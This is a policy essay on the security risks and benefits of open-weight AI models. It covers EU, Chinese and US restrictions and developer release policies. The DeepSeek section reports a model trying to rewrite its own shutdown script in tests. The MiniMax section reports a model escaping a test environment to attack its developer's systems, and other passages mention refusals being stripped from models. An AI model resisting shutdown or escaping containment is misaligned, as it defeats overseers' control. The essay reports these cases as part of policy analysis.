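The July letter compares open-weight models with open-source software, whose users have often found transparency more secure than secrecy. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) explains this advantage by describing security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate a response and spread the patch. Many people can help with each step in an open project, while a closed vendor has to do everything itself. Hugging Face adds that keeping code secret gives less protection than it used to, because AI can help analyse programs without their source code. Kim and colleagues' results support this, as the models in their experiments found a total of 146 flaws that could still crash a version of Windows released nine months later.

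But this is an argument for open code, which closed models can examine too. The Atlantic Council reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in part of the Firefox browser in twenty minutes, during a partnership between Anthropic and Mozilla. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers use the company's closed models to help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws. A project can therefore get much of the benefit of openness without anyone publishing a model's weights.

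Researchers have also learned a good deal about models themselves from outside scrutiny. CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights and found that politically sensitive terms in prompts made the model write less secure code. The *Deep Ignorance* team, which included EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, published its filtered models so that others could try to defeat their protections. By signing the letter, EleutherAI and Hugging Face endorsed its claim that a broad community can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards for them.

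Weights alone are harder to examine than source code, and developers seldom publish the training data that would help explain a model's behaviour. One exception is the research institute Ai2, which shares its training data and code as well as its weights (*Who gets to understand AI?*, 2026).

The comparison with software is weakest when somebody has to repair a flaw. The Atlantic Council recalls Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two flaws in widely reused open-source components that exposed a huge number of systems. In each case the maintainers published a corrected version, and users had a strong reason to install it because they were the ones at risk. The same is true when an open-weight model writes insecure code for its users. But if the model helps people attack others, the person who would have to install the safer version is the attacker:

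| Problem | Who is at risk | Who must install the fix | Effect of publishing a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in an open-source program | Its users | Its users | Protects everyone who installs it |
| Open-weight model that writes insecure code | Its users | Its users | Protects everyone who installs it |
| Open-weight model that helps with attacks | Other people | Attackers | Attackers keep the old copy |

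Researchers who discover a dangerous ability in a published model can warn defenders and help developers avoid the same mistake in the next model. They could do more good by finding it before release, while the developer can still remove the ability or withhold the model. This requires early access, which a developer can give them without publishing the weights.

### Dependence on a few closed suppliers

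The US order of June 2026 most clearly shows the danger of relying on closed suppliers. It barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic could not practically check nationality across a shared service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was therefore disabling both models for everyone, including American customers, on the day the order arrived.

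The US government lifted the restrictions 18 days later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An interruption of that length matters little to a company that takes 43 days to repair a flaw, the average in Verizon's data, but it could be disastrous for a company in the middle of an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face moved through several of its internal systems in a weekend.

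In June, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the company said that the ability that had worried the government was widely available in competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the government could restrict several suppliers at once. Sobhan reports that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

An organisation can protect itself from such an interruption by keeping a copy of an open-weight model. The model has to be able to do the urgent work, but it doesn't have to be the best available. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the closed models on AISI's short tasks. The danger of relying on closed suppliers is therefore a good reason to have capable open-weight models, but a weaker reason to release the weights of each new frontier model.

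Open weights don't remove every kind of concentration. The strongest open-weight models come from a few companies, most of them Chinese, and if thousands of organisations run the same model, a hidden flaw in it exposes all of them at once.

The July incident also supports the letter's warning that closed models can fail without outsiders seeing it. OpenAI's models got onto the internet on 8 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, after the intrusion was over. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. But the incident is also a reason for caution about publishing model weights, because OpenAI's models did the damage with some of their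 safeguards switched off, and anyone could run an equally capable open-weight model the same way.

### Whether attackers will get the ability anyway

Some supporters of openness go further and say open models make restrictions on closed ones pointless. Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to spend less effort on export bans and strict guardrails for closed models, and more on securing their own systems and those of companies. Uren cites a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and says the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 running locally.

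Later events partly support this argument. Uren asked governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. About five months after Mythos 5 came out, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it in AISI's network tests. But running Kimi K3.1 Pro privately takes hardware costing $100,000 or more, which few people have. The claim about Qwen 3.6 is untested. Provos's trouble with a small Qwen model gives some reason to doubt it, although that was a different version used for a different task.

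Restrictions on closed models give defenders time to prepare until an open-weight model catches up, which Astral Codex Ten says takes about six months. After that, they may hinder defenders more than attackers, as Hugging Face found. This suggests relaxing the limits on an ability once it is freely available, while keeping them for newer ones. Closed developers would still have a reason to watch for misuse, since hackers have mostly used hosted services in the cases where investigators could tell.

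Whether attackers will get an ability anyway also depends on what developers release, since very few criminal groups could train a model like Kimi K3 themselves. A developer whose model is well ahead of anything its rivals will release can't fairly say that withholding it would make little difference.

Astral Codex Ten, which describes itself as neutral, would rather wait than campaign now for a ban on open-weight models. It expects the first serious attacks to be limited and governments to act quickly after them. The median death toll of the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero, it notes, so an early AI-assisted attack would probably kill few people. It acknowledges that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes before a large one. A larger problem with waiting is that a later ban would stop only new releases, and attackers would still have the models that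 prompted the ban.

### Influence abroad

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if American developers stopped publishing weights, China would not slow down, and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead. It cites Chinese models' large share of downloads from Hugging Face and the more than 200,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. It predicts that the country whose models others build on will gain lasting influence over security, standards and trust.

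Downloads are weak evidence of that influence, and the article acknowledges that they do not translate directly into products or business use. A publisher of open weights also can't cut off its users as a closed supplier can. It may still shape which tools and formats developers learn to use, but it is unclear how this would change a government's decisions in a crisis.

Amodei considers openness largely irrelevant to the contest with China. The greater danger, in Amodei's view, is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them. Amodei therefore favours keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. Both measures are compatible with publishing American models, so a reader can accept Amodei's view without rejecting Just Security's.

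The argument about influence is strongest for models no more capable than those China has already published. Amazon's Ergo, for example, scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka uses. If it is no better at hacking or biology either, publishing it gave other countries an American alternative with little added risk. An American model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would win more users, but it would also give attackers abilities that no open-weight model has yet shown.

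## What governments and developers have done to limit release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction's effect depends largely on its timing. Governments and developers can act before release, at release, when a company hosts the model, or when someone uses it in an attack.

| Where a measure acts | Examples | What it can stop | What it cannot stop once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
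| Before release | Safety tests, filtered training data, chip export controls | Training or approval of a dangerous model | Use of any model that is already public |
| At release | Export licences, developers' own limits, delays | Publication of new weights | Copying and alteration of weights that are already public |
| At hosting | Identity checks, logs, filters | Misuse through companies that comply | Self-hosting, and use of companies that don't comply |
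| At use | Prosecution, repair of known flaws | Some attacks, whichever model the attacker has | Attacks on systems that nobody has repaired |

By early December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for developers, and China had proposed export controls that would cover the publication of weights. The United States had restricted foreign access to two closed models but had not banned open ones.

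### The European Union's duties before release

The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer makes available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. De Gregorio notes that uploading a model's files to Hugging Face counts as making it available, so the Act applies to Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as Mistral.

Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the Act waives this duty for those that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence. The waiver does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those that are among the most capable and could do large-scale harm. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious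 incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common way to estimate the number is:

calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how many it used, but leading models often train on at least that many, so K3 probably crossed it. DeepSeek's R1 probably falls below the threshold. The model it was built on, V3, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about a third of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Yet De Gregorio says R1 was the release that alarmed policymakers about open-weight models and hacking, and warns that a computing limit can miss dangerous models that are efficient and catch harmless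 ones that are inefficient. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first needs evidence of what the model can do.

When De Gregorio wrote in May 2025, it was unclear which licences counted as open-source. A definition that required developers to release the training data would have excluded Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek, while a loose one might have exempted risky models from scrutiny. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not require the training data, but they exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. DeepSeek's usual licence qualifies, but Meta's licence for Llama does not, because it requires the largest companies to ask for permission.

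The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There seems to be no public case yet of the Commission using these powers against a developer that had already published its weights. A withdrawal order could make the developer take down its own files but would not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

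The Act is therefore most useful for making developers look for dangers before publication. De Gregorio points out that many of the other measures it encourages, such as guarding the weights and monitoring use, stop working once the weights are public. The Act also largely does not cover people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

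### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

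The draft distinguishes between transferring a technology abroad and offering a service based on it. In published answers to reporters, China's commerce ministry explained how this would apply to AI models that contain restricted technology:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, website or app | Not an export |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export |
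| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model elsewhere abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

The ministry says that under an automatic licence, companies can essentially export as soon as they report it. The government would know in advance that a company was publishing a model, but would not ordinarily stop it. The draft would be stricter about installing a model for one foreign bank than about publishing it for anyone to download. That difference is hard to explain if the only aim is to prevent misuse, but it makes sense if Beijing also wants to encourage open source and keep track of commercial deals.

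The prohibition's effect on open-weight models depends largely on how officials would classify a general-purpose model that can also hack. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, even after the company had filtered the model's training data. If officials treated such a model as technology for generating malicious code, they could block its release, because a company can't get a licence for a prohibited technology. If the prohibition covers only tools made for that purpose, it would hardly affect the big releases. The ministry says that most items on the list have specific technical thresholds and that it will remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. Those thresholds will probably affect open-weight developers more than the category names will.

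#### Registration while the rules are pending

The rules do not appear to be final. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the public could comment until 15 November, and no final list seems to have come out by early December. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology. They decide for themselves whether their technology is listed.

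On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration to publish models openly and license them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the registration was not what first allowed either company to go abroad, since people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The registration does suggest that officials have a working procedure for open releases, although the news comes from a single account close to the government.

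Claims that the draft ends open release go well beyond this evidence. EconoTimes reported that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became public while the draft was open for comment. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, and Alibaba released another Qwen model in early December. These events better fit Catherine Thorbecke's view, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is not shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. With registration in place, officials could tighten control by taking longer to grant licences that are now automatic.

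A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to make Beijing limit the release of open models than the possibility that they could help dissidents organise, which people often suggest. In August, Webster doubted that dissident use would be the trigger, because Chinese internet users already have to verify their identities and the best models need expensive hardware. The attack on the Fengtai district government in Beijing, in which the hacker used Qwen and DeepSeek alongside Claude, was a small example of a cyber threat. The draft's items on malicious code and software flaws suggest that officials are also concerned about such threats.

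### Limits that Chinese developers set themselves

DeepSeek published its own rules for releasing weights on 3 December 2026. It assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels:

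| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis of the risk, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's "red lines", and committee approval |

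DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. If the committee finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that approval to offer a model as a hosted service does not cover publishing its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the policy also requires DeepSeek to test a model without its hosted service's filters before publishing the weights. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters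 and 12% with them, so testing only the hosted version would have missed most of this behaviour.

The L3 rule would probably not have stopped any open-weight release so far, at least for hacking. K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests but trailed GPT-6 Astra, so it would have been classed as L2. The upper limit also rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model, and the lower one rises with each stronger open-weight release, including those from less careful companies. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model after a thorough review, a competitor with the same policy can publish anything weaker as L1.

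DeepSeek's policy is stricter than Moonshot's aim of staying at least three months behind closed models, because DeepSeek's red lines don't depend on what competitors have released. But DeepSeek itself decides whether a model is far enough below those lines, and it only has to record the margin internally. 刘 cautions that it isn't yet clear whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

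#### MiniMax's two versions of M4

MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion weights that it unveiled in early December, and said it would provide them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that during testing and training, the company had observed the model break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, find numerous serious flaws in open-source software, and chain flaws together to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems.

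How well this works depends on how MiniMax made the public version, which Ma does not explain. If the company only trained M4 to refuse certain requests, attackers could probably undo the restriction easily. Filtering the training data would be harder to reverse, but filtering removed little of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Ma writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper that presents the restrictions as a sign of Chinese responsibility. An outside comparison of the two versions would be better evidence.

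The arrangement gives a head start only to some defenders in China. A foreign company that maintains one of the flawed programs would benefit only if the Chinese institutions reported what they found.

### American export controls

The US government's strongest action in 2026 was the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was an export control, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The Commerce Department required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States.

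China's draft exempts the use of hosted models and regulates the transfer of the model itself. The American order instead treated hosted use as an export, which is legally contestable. It took effect within hours because Anthropic ran every copy of its models. A similar order against Kimi K3 would have had no effect on people who had already downloaded it.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is before publication, when a government can require a licence to publish weights if the developer is within its jurisdiction and still has the only copies. The United States has not done this. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule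 before companies had to comply.

Governments can also restrict access to advanced chips, which can't be copied like files. AsiaOne credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. The controls can slow the development of new models but do nothing about existing ones. They may even encourage Chinese companies to publish weights. Webster notes that companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training new models, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for users.

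### What a ban on open-weight models would face

The release of K3 in July reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). By November a ban was still hypothetical. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

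A ban could forbid American developers to publish weights, forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models, or make it illegal to possess certain models. Forbidding publication would stop Amazon from releasing its next Ergo model, but it wouldn't stop Moonshot from releasing its next Kimi. Forbidding companies to use Chinese models would mostly affect those that obey the law, just as Meta's ban on military use of Llama mostly affected users who followed it. A ban on possession would in principle cover people who run models on their own hardware, but the police would have to find the files. A compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B fits on a memory stick, and K3 fits on a portable drive.

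Lawmakers would also have to say whether the ban covered the many American models adapted from Chinese ones. Researchers can sometimes trace a model's origin, but a small company that downloads one under an unfamiliar name may not know where it came from.

American courts might also block limits on releasing weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unclear whether that reasoning extends to weights, which people can't read. Even if it does, the government could argue that the danger justifies a restriction. It would have a stronger case for restricting a model that had shown dangerous hacking or biology skills in tests than for restricting all models above a certain size.

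Other countries would not have to follow an American ban. Governments that build on American open-weight models would lose future versions and might turn to Chinese ones. The order against Anthropic had already given them a reason to worry about depending on Washington. A ban that included Chinese models would also remove defensive tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its July breach.

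Stopping new releases of the most capable models is more feasible than removing old ones, because few companies can train such models and most of those companies are in the United States or China. If both governments required approval before publication, they could prevent or delay most of these releases, but they are a long way from agreeing to do that. AsiaOne reports that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, which could at least help each government learn what worries the other.

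### Duties on companies that host models

Governments could require inference providers to verify customers' identities, keep logs, look for signs of attacks and share information about the users they ban. Hackers in the reported cases mostly relied on hosted models, which these rules would cover.

The provider is also better placed than the developer to carry out such duties. De Gregorio makes a similar argument about marks that identify AI-generated content. Users can easily remove or bypass these marks when they are part of an open-weight model, so De Gregorio thinks it makes more sense to apply the duty to the finished application. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. De Gregorio thinks such liability rules also favour closed models, because an open-weight developer can't see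 or control what others do with its work.

China already regulates domestic hosts heavily, and Webster calls its rules for hosted AI services unusually well developed, especially for censorship and monitoring. The rules show that a state can impose detailed duties on hosts, but also that it can use those duties to watch its critics.

A provider that looks for attackers will also flag many innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are planning attacks, and its system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Even with that detection rate, automatic bans would mostly harm innocent people, many of them security researchers, whose requests look most like an attacker's. Having people review the flagged accounts would help, but a cheap provider may not want to pay for it.

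Attackers could also move to a provider in a country without such duties, and they need only one that doesn't check its customers. Some would steal access or run the model themselves. However, running the largest models is expensive, so duties on hosts would be most effective for the most capable open-weight models and least effective for those that fit on a laptop. The duties will become less effective as smaller models improve.

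Websites that share models, such as Hugging Face, could remove versions advertised as lacking safeguards, which would make them harder for casual users to find. This would do less to stop a skilled group, which could remove the refusals from an ordinary release. Researchers who study how safeguards fail would also lose useful material.

### Delayed release and faster repairs

Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it on their own service or to selected testers before they release the weights. Moonshot waited 12 days before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, which was too little time for outside tests to affect the release. AISI published its results 34 days after the weights came out. The British and American assessment of K3 was ready in time but included only a few tests.

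Twelve days is also short compared with the 43 days organisations take on average to fix a critical flaw, according to the Verizon data. A delay of two or three months would allow time for fuller tests and for organisations to fix many flaws. It would slow legitimate users' progress somewhat, though they could use the hosted version in the meantime. Staged release therefore seems better than immediate publication or a permanent ban for a model substantially more capable than existing open-weight ones, but the delay would bring little benefit for a weaker model.

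Repairing software flaws faster helps against attackers who use already public models, closed models or no AI. Returning to the average speed of a year earlier would save an average of 11 days per flaw, nearly as much time as Moonshot's delay provided on a single release. This would not require approval from the Chinese or US government, but it would require money and staff, which small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers often lack. De Gregorio recommends that governments support AI tools for defence and share information about attacks more widely, but neither will help much if nobody has time to install the repairs.

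The case for withholding or delaying weights is stronger for a model with dangerous biological abilities than for one that is equally far ahead at hacking, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be patched quickly the way software flaws often can.
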